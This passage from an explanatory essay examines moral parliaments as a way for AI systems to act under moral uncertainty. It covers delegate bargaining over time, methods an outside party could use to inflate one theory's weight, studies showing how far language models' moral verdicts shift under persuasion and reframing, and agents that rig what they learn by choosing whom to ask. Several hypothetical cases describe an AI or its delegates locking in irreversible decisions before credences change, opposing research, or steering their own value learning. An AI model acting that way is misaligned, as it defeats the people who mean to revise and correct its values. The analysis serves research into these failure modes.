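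One commenter thought ordinary reasoning already explains the sensible part of Dai's conclusion. A donor who divides money between the near and far future should give more to near-term causes after learning that the far future is smaller than it seemed. That seems right, but the donor would change the split because of what the money can now achieve. Under Tom and Eve's deal, Tom loses his last dollar even if he could still do a great deal of good with it in a small universe.

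A later online essay applies the same reasoning to power. Suppose a theory based on moral rules gives equal weight to how every person behaves, while a theory that adds up welfare gives the most weight to how influential people behave. Before knowing how powerful the agent will be, the two theories' delegates might agree that the rule-based theory will govern if the agent turns out to be ordinary and the welfare theory if it becomes a leader. In the essay's example, the least influential 75 per cent of people account for 75 per cent of what matters on the rule-based theory but only about 38 per cent on the welfare theory. An AI whose delegates made this deal would follow moral rules most carefully in the jobs where it had the least power.

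### Why not forbid such deals?

Forbidding delegates to trade across time or possible worlds would prevent these results, but Dai pointed out that without such trades an agent will probably make dominated choices, as the city did with its three projects. Dai said the puzzle had increased their doubts about moral parliaments, but thought it might also be a problem for other ways of handling moral uncertainty.

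Harry Lloyd, one of the authors of the Moral Marketplace Theory, has a case that shows how much a ban could cost. An agent has a budget of 100 units now and will have another 100 later. The first budget can go to a museum or a school, and the second to the school or a marsh. (The numbers are Lloyd's, but the causes are invented to replace letters.) Each unit scores as follows:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
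|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 1 |
| School | 2 | 2 |
| Marsh | 1 | 10 |

Each theory has 50 per cent credence, and its delegates own half of each budget. If the delegates can't trade, the museum gets 50 units, the marsh 50 and the school 100, and each theory scores 750. If Theory 2's delegates give their half of the first budget to the museum, and Theory 1's delegates give their half of the second to the marsh in return, each theory scores 1,100.

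Smaller restrictions don't seem to solve Dai's puzzle. In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, a forum thread started by richard_ngo (2019), another participant suggested that all delegates discount future benefits at the same rate. But even a perfectly patient Eve would have only one life to live, so she would have little use for a larger universe and could still trade with Tom. A commenter on the 2014 post proposed that delegates make only deals whose terms depend on what the agent discovers later, but the terms of Tom and Eve's deal already do.

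Dai wrote in the 2019 thread that the puzzle seemed to be "a central open problem" for the parliament, and that philosophers had done very little work on it.

Another commenter under the 2014 post thought the parliament had a general "problem regarding time". Part of this was the familiar dilemma between narrow votes and one vote on everything, but the commenter added that a single vote on all future policies needs some way to let the agent learn about ethics. The commenter's best suggestion was that the delegates bargain over plans with a branch for every way the credences might change, weighted by probability, though the commenter admitted this was even messier. Another weakness is that today's delegates would write those branches, and they may have no interest in what the agent learns.

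### Keeping only the deals one would make today

Lloyd replied to Dai's puzzle in a comment under Plant's essay. He argued that an agent should be bound by the deals its delegates would have made at the time with the empirical evidence it has now, rather than the deals they made on poor evidence. If Tom had known the universe was small, he wouldn't have risked his million dollars for a payment he could never receive. On this view, he keeps the money and the total utilitarian delegates keep their votes.

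This gives the intuitive answer, but it is bad for delegates who trade for insurance. In another of Lloyd's cases, an agent has 100 units to spend now and a one in five chance of getting 100 more later. Two theories each own half of the money. The later money could go to a project that Theory 1 values at minus sixteen points per unit spent, while Theory 2 mildly favours it. Theory 1's delegates therefore spend their half of today's budget as Theory 2's delegates prefer. In return, Theory 2's delegates promise to divert about 25 units from the project if the later money arrives.

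Suppose the money does arrive. Lloyd's rule then holds the delegates to the deal they would have made if they had known it would. Theory 1's concession would have secured a promise of only about 5 units in that deal, because 5 units for certain are worth the same as a one in five chance of 25. Theory 1 therefore gets only a fifth of the protection it bargained for. If the money doesn't arrive, Theory 1 gets nothing for its concession, as with any insurance policy.

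These are the scores each theory could expect at the start, calculated from Lloyd's numbers:

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 100 |
| Deal kept | 35.7 | 114.7 |
| Deal revised once the money arrives | −32.9 | 142.9 |

If the agent revises the deal, Theory 1 does worse than if its delegates had refused to make one. In Lloyd's model they agree anyway, because they believe that contracts about later choices will be strictly enforced. This belief is false, like the belief in Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery. Delegates with memories would notice that such deals are rarely honored in full and stop making them. The theories would then lose the gains that made Dai reluctant to forbid trade.

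A defender of the rule could say that no imaginary delegate has a right to what it was promised, and that a rule for moral uncertainty should tell the agent what to do given everything it now knows. This is a strong reply for a single choice, but an AI that followed the rule for years would regularly give less than it promised to the theories that put the most weight on preventing rare disasters.

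### Does the reply cover changes in moral credence?

The comment mentions only empirical evidence, so it doesn't help the utilitarian delegates who gave up their votes for next year's donation and whose number then fell from ten to two. This happened because the agent became less confident in utilitarianism, and better information about the world wouldn't have led the original ten to make a different deal.

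Lloyd has also proposed a fuller rule that covers this. Before each choice, the agent reconstructs all the moral choices it has faced so far, giving each theory a share of resources that matches its current credence. It works out what the delegates would have agreed to with those shares and today's evidence, and then does what they would do now. On this view, an agent's past credences should constrain it no more than its past evidence does.

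The museum and the marsh show what this means in practice. Theory 2's delegates have kept their side of the deal, and all of the first budget has gone to the museum. Then a new argument cuts the agent's credence in Theory 2 from 50 to 10 per cent. The agent could treat the second budget in three ways:

| | Units for the marsh | Theory 1's total | Theory 2's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original deal | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
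| Ignore the deal and split by today's credences | 10 | 1,190 | 380 |
| Apply Lloyd's rule | about 51 | 1,149 | 705 |

Keeping the deal would give a theory with 10 per cent credence control of an entire budget. Ignoring it would leave Theory 2 worse off than if its delegates had made no deal and spent their own half of the first budget on the school, which would have given it a score of 430. Lloyd's rule gives the marsh about half the money, which is still a large share for a theory with 10 per cent credence. The delegates can agree to this because, for each unit moved from the school to the marsh, Theory 1 loses only one point and Theory 2 gains eight.

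In this case, Theory 2 still gains from having made the deal. But the rule can also reward a theory for a concession it never made. Suppose the agent was certain of Theory 1 when it gave the first budget to the museum, and only later came to give each theory 50 per cent credence. Lloyd's rule would give the entire second budget to the marsh, as if Theory 2's delegates had given up half of the first in exchange. This could be fair, since Theory 1 did get all the money the first time. But it means that a theory can be compensated for decisions made years before it had any delegates.

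The rule treats drift the same way as evidence, because it uses today's credences wherever they came from. If a software update cut Theory 2 to 10 per cent, its delegates would lose half the marsh money even though nobody had given a reason to doubt the theory. A later update could restore the credence, but by then the money would be gone.

It would also take a lot of computation. An AI that reconstructed its history at each of a thousand moral decisions would have to model 500,500 choices in all. Lloyd grants that the theory is complicated, but replies that its best rivals are too, and suggests that people could use a simpler procedure that approximates it. An AI could keep the computation manageable by reconstructing only the choices linked by a deal, though somebody would have to decide which choices those were.

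### Who would vote for more moral research?

If credences determine power, delegates will care about what the AI learns. As an illustration, suppose an AI has 60 per cent credence in Theory A and 40 per cent in Theory B, and it can commission a study of the arguments. The study is equally likely to move its credence in Theory A to 75 or to 45 per cent. The delegates' attitude depends on the voting rule and on what they expect the study to find:

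| | Without the study | With the study, by the AI's own odds | With the study, if one is certain of the theory in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average share of seats | 60 | 60 | 63.75 |
| B's average share of seats | 40 | 40 | 45.6 |
| A's chance of holding a majority | 100% | 50% | 62.5% |
| B's chance of holding a majority | 0% | 50% | 68.75% |

Under majority rule, Theory A's delegates already get everything they want, so the study can only hurt them. Even if they are certain that their theory is true, they must allow a 37.5 per cent chance that the study will wrongly count against it and they will lose control. They will oppose the study even if it is free, and as the majority they can stop it. Theory B's delegates have nothing to lose and would give up a lot for the study to go ahead.

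Under proportional chances, a delegate's prospects depend on its share of the seats. By the AI's own odds, Theory A's average share is still 60, so its delegates have no reason to object on that ground. Someone certain of Theory A would expect a larger share, because a good study is more likely to support Theory A if it is true. The probability of support is then 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6, or 62.5 per cent, and Theory A's average share is 0.625 × 75 + 0.375 × 45, or 63.75. By the same calculation, someone certain of Theory B would expect Theory B's share to average 45.6.

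Both sides can therefore expect to gain from the same study. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) proves a more general result. Under certain conditions on how beliefs and evidence are ordered, two people who start with different beliefs each expect more informative evidence to bring the other's average estimate closer to their own initial one. In the example, the expected gain is the variance of the AI's future credence divided by the theory's present credence. The variance is 15², or 225, so Theory A's delegates expect to gain 225 ÷ 60 = 3.75 points and Theory B's expect to gain 225 ÷ 40 = 5.6. Under proportional chances, the delegates of the theory with lower credence expect to gain more from research.

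What happens to old bargains therefore depends largely on whether delegates are certain of their own theories or share the AI's doubts. This issue came up in the discussion of Plant's essay, where one worry was that bargaining makes an agent undervalue moral information. Lloyd illustrated the worry with an oracle that will reveal, for a small fee, which of two equally credible theories is true. Intuitively, the agent should consult it. But if each theory's delegates think the oracle is as likely to endorse the other theory as their own, they may feel they have as much to lose as to gain from consulting it.

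Lloyd argues that each delegate should be certain of its own theory. In one example, an agent will spend 100 units and can first pay an oracle to reveal which of two theories is true. Each theory's favourite cause scores 10 per unit on that theory and −10 on the other, while a compromise scores 9 on both. Without the oracle, the delegates settle on the compromise, and each theory gets 900. Delegates who are certain that the oracle will confirm their theory expect 1,000 minus the fee, so they will pay up to 100 to consult it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness gives the same limit if both theories' scores are measured in the same unit. Delegates who share the agent's doubts expect zero, the average of an even chance of 1,000 or −1,000, so they would turn down the oracle even if it were free.

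So Lloyd's stipulation preserves the value of moral information in this case, but delegates who expect the evidence to favour them still have a reason to bet on it. Before the study of Theories A and B, both sides would accept a bet in which the theory that gains credence takes 25 extra seats from the other. Theory A's delegates think they have a 62.5 per cent chance of winning, and Theory B's think they have a 68.75 per cent chance. After the study and the bet, Theory A would have either 100 seats or 20, a change of 40 points when the study would justify only 15.

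Delegates who share the AI's doubts wouldn't make that bet, but they might agree to something worse, a contract that fixes the division of seats forever, whatever the AI later learns about ethics. Suppose a theory's score is the square root of its number of seats, so that each extra seat helps a little less than the one before. Theory A scores 7.75 with 60 seats and would average 7.68 if the study went ahead. Theory B scores 6.32 with 40 seats and would average 6.21 with the study. Both would therefore be better off signing a contract that kept the seats at 60 and 40. A plan with a branch for every possible change in credence would face the same problem, because these delegates would write the same division of seats into every branch.

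Language models acting as delegates would probably be somewhere in between. A model told to defend a theory might still predict a study's results fairly neutrally, especially if all the delegates were copies of one model. Designers who wanted Lloyd's result would have to get each delegate to expect its own side to be proved right, which could make it a worse judge of evidence in every other debate.

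### Why a declining majority would act early

A delegate that can't block a study can try to make the study's result matter less. Suppose an AI runs a river valley for ten years under majority rule, and Theory A's delegates want water for farms. They can either rent pumps, which are worth 8 points a year to their theory as long as they keep their majority, or build a dam, which is worth only 7 points a year but which a later majority can't remove.

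If Theory A's delegates were sure of staying in power, they would rent the pumps and get 80 points instead of the 70 from building the dam. But outside researchers will publish the study at the end of the first year, and Theory A may lose its majority as a result. By the AI's own odds, the pumps are then worth 8 + 0.5 × 72, or 44 points, and even someone certain of Theory A would value them at only 53. The delegates therefore build the dam. They would choose the pumps only if their chance of keeping control were above about 86 per cent.

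On Theory A, the dam is worse than secure access to the pumps. Suppose it is also much worse than the pumps on Theory B, which values the wild river. Both sides would gain if Theory B's delegates promised to keep renting the pumps whatever the study found, but Theory A's delegates need to know whether that promise would survive a change of majority. If old deals lapse or shrink when credences change, as they do under Lloyd's rule, Theory A's delegates have good reason to prefer the dam, which would outlast the change. Making old deals always hold would remove the need for the dam, but the AI may then spend years renting pumps for a theory it no longer believes.

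Drifting credences create the same pressure even without a study. Delegates who expect their theory to lose five points of credence with every software update would gladly trade next year's votes for votes now. If they can't find a partner, they will look for decisions that later votes can't reverse, such as spending reserves, signing long contracts or writing rules for the AI's successor. They might also try to influence which arguments the AI reads.

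Proportional chances voting and bargaining reduce the danger because a slim majority no longer decides everything. With a real lottery, Theory A's delegates would still have a 60 per cent chance of getting the dam built in the first year, and they could try again each year until they won. Bargaining protects the river only if Theory B's delegates can offer something that Theory A's delegates value more than a lasting dam.

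This is awkward for an AI that is supposed to keep options open while people work out what is right. The AI as a whole has a reason to wait, because it may learn which theory is true, but a delegate that is certain of its own theory thinks waiting only gives the AI time to be persuaded of something else. The delegate's incentive to act is strongest just before important research comes out, when waiting would be most useful.

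The delegates of a rising theory have the opposite incentive. Theory B's delegates would put off every decision they could until after the study, even if the farms needed water in the first year.

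## How could someone inflate the weight of one theory?

The AI in the river valley decides by majority rule whether water goes to farms or stays in the wild river. A company that sells irrigation equipment would profit if Theory A, which favours the farms, kept its majority. The company has no delegates, but it could try to change four things that the parliament takes as given:

| What the company tries to change | How it might do so |
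|---|---|
| The credence in Theory A | send the AI arguments for Theory A only, or skew the data and feedback it learns from |
| The list of theories | get the AI to list Theory A in several versions |
| The claimed stakes | convince the AI that on Theory A every lost harvest is a catastrophe |
| The description of the situation | report an emergency in which the AI relies more on Theory A |

Theory A's own delegates could use the same methods if they had any control over what the AI reads. A parliament resists some of these methods well and has almost no protection against others.

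### One-sided evidence

Suppose there are ten good arguments for Theory A and ten for Theory B, all independent, and each should multiply the odds on its theory by 1.2. An AI that starts with 50 per cent credence in each theory and reads all twenty arguments will still be at 50 per cent. If the company sends only the ten for Theory A, the AI's credence in Theory A rises to 86 per cent. All ten arguments are sound, so the AI would find nothing wrong if it checked them one at a time. To correct the error, it would have to know how the company chose them, or look for the other ten itself.

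The company may be able to change the seats without approaching the AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes a version of the parliament in which each theory's seats depend on how likely people think the theory is, so anyone who changes people's minds also changes the seats. Chatbots may be good at this. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which 53 participants rated moral scenarios and then discussed eight of them with chatbots. For four scenarios, the chatbot was instructed to shift the participant's judgement towards either a stricter or a more lenient standard. The ratings moved in the intended direction by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, and two weeks later the shift had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1. Discussing the other four scenarios with a control chatbot didn't change the ratings. The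 participants didn't realise that one chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found both equally convincing. The sample was small, and the participants judged particular scenarios rather than moral theories, so we can't infer from the result how many seats such a campaign could move.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) warned that people with no technical knowledge could manipulate an AI system just by interacting with it, slowly training it away from moral behaviour. They could also do this by accident. If the valley's farmers use the AI every day and its anglers use it once a year, and the AI adjusts its credences after each user's feedback, Theory A will gain seats even if nobody intends it.

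### Ten versions of one theory

In Newberry and Ord's example, dividing 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism equally among ten varieties leaves each with 9 per cent, so My Favourite Theory follows egoism, which has 10 per cent. My Favourite Option gives the same result as before the division, as long as the ten varieties recommend the same option. A parliament still has ninety utilitarian delegates, and maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) also gives the same result as before, because the ten weights of 9 per cent add up to 90.

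This protection depends on where the new varieties get their credence. Suppose an AI scores every theory on its list for plausibility and then scales the scores so they add up to 100 per cent. The list contains egoism, with a score of 10, and one utilitarian theory, with a score of 9. Somebody then gets nine more varieties of utilitarianism onto the list, and each also scores 9 because it is about as plausible as the original.

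| | Utilitarian delegates | Egoist delegates | My Favourite Theory follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One utilitarian theory at 90% | 90 | 10 | utilitarianism |
| The same 90% divided among ten varieties | 90 | 10 | egoism |
| One utilitarian theory scoring 9, egoism scoring 10 | 47 | 53 | egoism |
| Ten varieties scoring 9 each, egoism scoring 10 | 90 | 10 | egoism |

The utilitarians gain 43 seats and a huge majority, though nobody has given the AI a reason to find utilitarianism more plausible. My Favourite Option and MEC are equally vulnerable, because they also depend on the total weight of the utilitarian varieties. My Favourite Theory does badly when somebody divides a theory, but this trick doesn't affect it, because no single variety gets more weight than egoism.

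The trick and an honest division of 90 per cent produce the same parliament, with ten varieties at 9 per cent each and egoism at 10 per cent. An auditor who saw only the current seats couldn't tell which had happened, and would need a record of what the AI did with its credences when each variety joined the list.

A rule that the total for utilitarianism can never rise when a new variety appears would be too strict. Suppose the AI doubts utilitarianism mainly because it seems to require people to give away almost everything they own. If a philosopher then develops a version without that requirement, the new version deserves some credence that the old one never had. The AI therefore has to judge how much two theories overlap whenever the list grows, even though counting delegates was supposed to make it unimportant where one theory ends and another begins.

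In some kinds of bargaining, listing a theory twice can increase its influence even when its total credence stays the same. In the dispute over the coast, two equally credible theories could each expect 50 from a coin toss. Equal halves gave each a gain of 20, while the large harbour gave Theory 1 a gain of 30 and Theory 2 a gain of 10, so equal halves had the higher Nash product, 400 against 300. Now suppose the AI lists Theory 1 twice, at 25 per cent each, and treats the copies as separate bargainers. If the formula doesn't use credences as exponents, the large harbour wins, with a product of 30 × 30 × 10 = 9,000 against 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 for equal halves. Anyone who used Kaczmarek and colleagues' version, which has no exponents, would have to make sure that copies bargain as one party.

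Splitting a theory into varieties can also weaken it. If each of the ten utilitarian varieties prefers a slightly different charity, each charity gets 9 votes and the egoists' option wins with 10. The utilitarian delegates would have good reason to agree on one charity before voting, but a rival could make that harder by drawing attention to their disagreements.

### Higher stakes

A parliament resists exaggerated stakes better than it resists other kinds of manipulation. The vaccination programme is worth +10 on theories with 99 per cent of the AI's credence and −1 on a theory with the other 1 per cent, so its expected choiceworthiness is 9.89. If somebody convinces the AI that compulsory vaccination is one of the worst possible wrongs on the small theory, worth −1,000, the figure falls to −0.1 and an AI using MEC cancels the programme, even though it still thinks that theory is 99 per cent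 likely to be false. In a parliament, the theory would have one delegate in a hundred both before and after the change. As Newberry and Ord point out, a theory can't gain influence overall just by treating more situations as high-stakes.

An attack on MEC can therefore be cheap. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human being. An attacker wouldn't have to make this theory plausible, only get it onto the list with a tiny credence. (This is the fanaticism problem, with somebody causing it on purpose.)

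Claims about stakes can still affect which decisions a parliament discusses. If the parliament meets only when the stakes are more than trivial, the irrigation company could keep a decision from reaching it by making the decision sound trivial.

### A description that changes the weights

An AI may have good reasons to rely on different theories in different situations. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use the example of FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital that has time to deal with only one of two fires. The country is under a blockade, and one room contains scarce insulin while the other contains an unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade will last, which a small robot can't work out in time, so Szabo and Modgil think FROBO should rely less on utilitarian calculations.

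Each theory gets a factor between 0 and 1 for how well it copes with the circumstances. In one method, the robot multiplies its credence in each theory by that theory's factor, separately for each action, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose FROBO starts with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in deontology. If the factors for the left room are 0.1 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology, the weights for that room become 13 and 87 per cent.

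The method can make MEC choose an option that every theory ranks lower. Szabo and Modgil show this with act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences. FROBO has too little computing power to calculate consequences reliably for either room. But two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives that applies to the patient, so that theory keeps its full weight in the right room.

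| | Score for left room | Weight for left room | Score for right room | Weight for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories prefer the left room, but FROBO goes right. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires a rule to rank one option above another whenever every theory does.

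Szabo and Modgil argue that this isn't a flaw, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern within groups reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men in most of the largest departments but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that were hard to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't give FROBO a good reason to go right. Both theories score the left room 1 point higher. If FROBO used the same weights for both rooms, the left room would win by 1 whatever those weights were. The right room wins only because most of the weight there falls on the theory that gives higher scores to everything. A parliament with a single set of delegates would vote unanimously for the left room.

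Szabo and Modgil also prove that, with either of their two methods, every set of weights results from some description of the context, unless it gives a theory a weight of exactly 0 or 1. They don't apply this to attackers, but it means that whoever describes the situation could choose the weights without making a moral argument. The irrigation company might report a drought so severe that the AI has no time to calculate the effects on the river. A real system would probably allow fewer adjustments and limit their size. It could also leave the credences alone and treat an unreliable forecast as ordinary uncertainty about the facts. The company could then still lie about the drought, but the lie wouldn't change how many delegates each theory has.

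### From 49 to 51 per cent

A small push matters more when an AI will use the same credences many times. Suppose two theories disagree about each of the next thousand decisions and can't find a compromise on any of them. Somebody raises the credence in one theory from 49 to 51 per cent:

| | Decisions won at 49% | Decisions won at 51% |
|---|---|---|
| The option with the most votes wins | 0 | 1,000 |
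| A lottery in proportion to votes decides each time | 490 on average | 510 on average |

Newberry and Ord's pretend lottery belongs in the first row because no compromise is available. Under MEC, a shift of two points changes only the decisions that were already close.

Briefly inflating a theory's weight can be enough. If Theory A reaches 51 per cent for a month, its delegates can use that month to build the dam, which will still be there when the credence falls back to 49. The benefit also grows with the number of decisions, so a company that would never bother to influence one dinner might spend a great deal to influence a thousand contracts.

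Pushes can also accumulate. Suppose a theory starts at 20 per cent, and each conversation with one of its supporters raises the odds on it by 2 per cent. The first conversation moves the credence to 20.3 per cent, which nobody would notice. After about seventy conversations it reaches 50 per cent, and after a hundred it reaches 64. An AI that reasoned well would count each argument only once, but this is harder if a thousand copies of the system each hear the same argument from a different user and report it to a shared store of credences as if it were new.

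The AI may also respond to a false credence immediately. Ecoffet and Lehman found that they could train agents under a wide range of credences and make the credence an input, so that a designer could change it without retraining if the moral arguments changed. But anyone else who could alter that input could also change the agent's behaviour.

### How far do language models' moral judgements move?

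Experiments on language models measure the models' judgements about particular cases, not their credences inside an explicit moral parliament. The experiments are still relevant because an AI might set its credences by asking a language model which moral arguments it finds convincing. But a judgement near the threshold between yes and no can flip after a tiny change, so a high rate of flips doesn't always mean that the underlying opinion has changed much.

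Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested the effect of sustained argument. They paired models from different families and gave them 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. In one condition, the models debated for up to ten rounds. In another, one model used information to try to talk the other out of its initial position. The researchers then repeated the original question and also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position.

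| | Stated view changed after debate | Stated view changed after persuasion | Action changed after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 19.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 25.0% |

GPT-5's changes were substantial, averaging 29 points away from its starting position on a 0 to 100 scale of agreement. The persuading model argued against whatever GPT-5 had first said, so if GPT-5 had been responding only to the quality of the arguments, its first answers must have been wrong nearly three quarters of the time. It seems more likely that GPT-5 often changed its answers because the other model kept arguing.

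Geng and colleagues also had models read long political texts. After reading material from the opposing side, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2 per cent of political questions and GPT-5 on 13.5 per cent. When the models did their own research instead, the figures fell to 10.8 and 1.7 per cent, possibly because they came across a wider range of views. If so, the irrigation company could use the choice of what the AI reads to influence its views.

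Changing how someone tells a story can matter more than adding a persuasive remark. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in eleven ways while keeping the underlying conflict the same, then used four models to judge who, if anyone, was at fault. For a smaller set of dilemmas, they changed only how they asked for the verdict.

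| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None: models disagreed with themselves when asked again | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone agrees with me" | 10.8% |
| Retelling the story from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt | 22.5% |

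The persuasive remarks had little effect beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency, and some backfired. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models first said that nobody was at fault, but blamed him when the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Across all the rewritten dilemmas, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed the other person. Verdicts in close cases are the easiest to change, and an AI would be most likely to send those cases to a moral parliament.

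These four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that reason at length before answering, and 19.4 per cent of those models' verdicts still changed depending on how the question was asked.

Models also change their answers when they are given no argument. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favoured a certain answer. On moral questions, strong endorsements led models to give up 37.1 per cent of the answers that matched the benchmark and to correct 36.8 per cent of those that didn't. The models varied widely, with GPT-4o giving up 13 per cent of its matching answers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 68 per cent. On factual questions, models followed helpful endorsements 40.2 per cent of the time and misleading ones 31.8 per cent of the time.

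Kim and Flanigan's experiment supports the claim that a bare endorsement can change a model's moral answer better than it supports their conclusion that models can't tell good moral pressure from bad. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. If a model's answers have no connection to the benchmark's, helpful and misleading endorsements are equally arbitrary to it, and we should expect it to follow both at the same rate.

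An ally can help a model hold its position. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compared models that faced three opponents with models that faced two opponents and had one ally. Having an ally cut GPT-4o's odds of switching sides to about one seventieth of what they were against three opponents, and DeepSeek V3.2's to a little over a quarter. This gives some support to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which suggests that a moral parliament's several overlapping parts would make an AI "less gameable". An attacker might have to win over several delegates instead of one model, though an attacker who can change the theories' weights doesn't have to win over any.

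A change of opinion may also have little effect on what an AI does. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, carried out web research after another party had tried to change its opinion on a general issue. On most measures, it behaved much as it did without persuasion. Geng and colleagues found larger effects on behaviour, but their tasks were designed so that each action reflected the opinion.

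Geng and colleagues, Kim and Flanigan, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva all changed only what the models read in a conversation, not their training, so GPT-5 would begin a new conversation with its old opinions. An AI with a moral parliament would lose this protection if it saved its revised credences after each discussion, because one persuasive conversation could then affect every later vote.

### An AI that chooses whom to ask

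An AI can also shift its own credences. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already acting on it. Its example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The child can score 10 by the banker's standard but only 1 by the doctor's. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and wants the highest score by whichever standard it ends up with, it will ask the mother.

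Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point by either standard. The child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 by the banker's standard, and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. The child has made a dominated choice in order to control what it learns.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can change what it will learn on average. A process that isn't riggable can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it will want the other side to win. Whatever it does, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so it can't rig the process. But it has a reason to reverse the rule, because losing at chess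 on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, Armstrong and colleagues propose a stronger condition. They call a process uninfluenceable if what the agent learns depends only on facts about the world.

An AI that judged its success by the moral theories it ended up believing would have the same motive as the child, and would look for advisers who recommend undemanding theories. The delegates in a parliament judge outcomes by their own theories, so Theory B's delegates gain nothing if the AI converts to an easier view. But a majority that decides whom to consult has a reason to choose advisers who agree with it, and may prefer to consult no one. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned to avoid them and collect the banker's money while it was still officially uncertain. Theory A's delegates had a similar reason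 to oppose the study.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest having the agent follow the answer it would have received if it had never influenced anyone. They compare this to telling an AI to pursue whatever goal people would have written in an hour if they had not switched it on. The AI could still write its own note, but it could learn nothing from that note about what people would otherwise have written. A parliament could likewise use the credences that a chosen panel would have reached without the AI. This would stop the AI from gaining seats for a theory by lobbying the panel. But if the AI helped the panel discover an excellent moral argument, the seats could never reflect it.

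*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes other approaches, such as penalising a system heavily for influencing people or having it plan as though its outputs had no effect on their opinions. The second relies on a false belief, as the pretend lottery does, and a capable system might notice the evidence against it.

The main reason to give an AI a moral parliament as an interim rule, instead of fixed values, is that people can revise the weights later. But Armstrong and colleagues write that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable.

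### Manipulation and good arguments

An AI that ignored all attempts to change its moral views would be safe from the irrigation company but would also keep its mistakes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* points out that an advanced AI built in the 1960s would have absorbed the racism, sexism and hostility to gay people that were common then. If its makers had protected its credences against persuasion, civil rights campaigners would have had as much trouble changing them as fraudsters would. Limiting how fast credences can change has the same drawback to a lesser degree.

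Kim and Flanigan's results suggest how this might happen with a simple defence. When they told the models to judge each moral question independently of what other people thought, the models followed fewer misleading endorsements (16.3 per cent, down from 37.1) but also fewer helpful ones (17.2 per cent, down from 36.8). Asking the models to reason step by step raised both rates to about 51 per cent. The endorsements contained no arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that telling models to judge independently would also block a good argument. On factual questions, where the models had some knowledge to check a claim against, that instruction made them somewhat better at telling helpful endorsements from misleading ones.

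A definition of manipulation could help an AI decide what to resist. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes manipulation of people by AI systems as undermining their ability to reason, in a way that isn't transparent and that benefits the manipulator or a third party. The same description fits someone who repeats a claim under a thousand false names until an AI believes it. The definition doesn't settle every case. The irrigation company's ten arguments are all sound and appeal to reason, but the company hides that it left out the other ten. Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden at all.

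The AI also shouldn't judge an argument by who sends it. If the company pays a philosopher to write the best defence of Theory A, the defence may be correct, and the AI should give it the same weight as if a disinterested scholar had written it. It should then look for the best defence of Theory B, which nobody has paid for.

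## Would a single weighted score be more stable than a parliament?

Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) means picking the option with the highest credence-weighted score. It uses no delegates, so nobody can break a promise, misreport a ranking or rush a dam through before losing a majority.

If the AI keeps the same credences and measures every theory on one fixed scale, it can give any plan a single score, whether the plan covers an afternoon or thirty years. The scores put all plans in a consistent order, so the AI can't prefer a clinic to a nature reserve, the reserve to an archive and the archive to the clinic. If every theory ranks one plan above another, that plan also gets the higher score, so the AI never knowingly picks the lower-ranked one.

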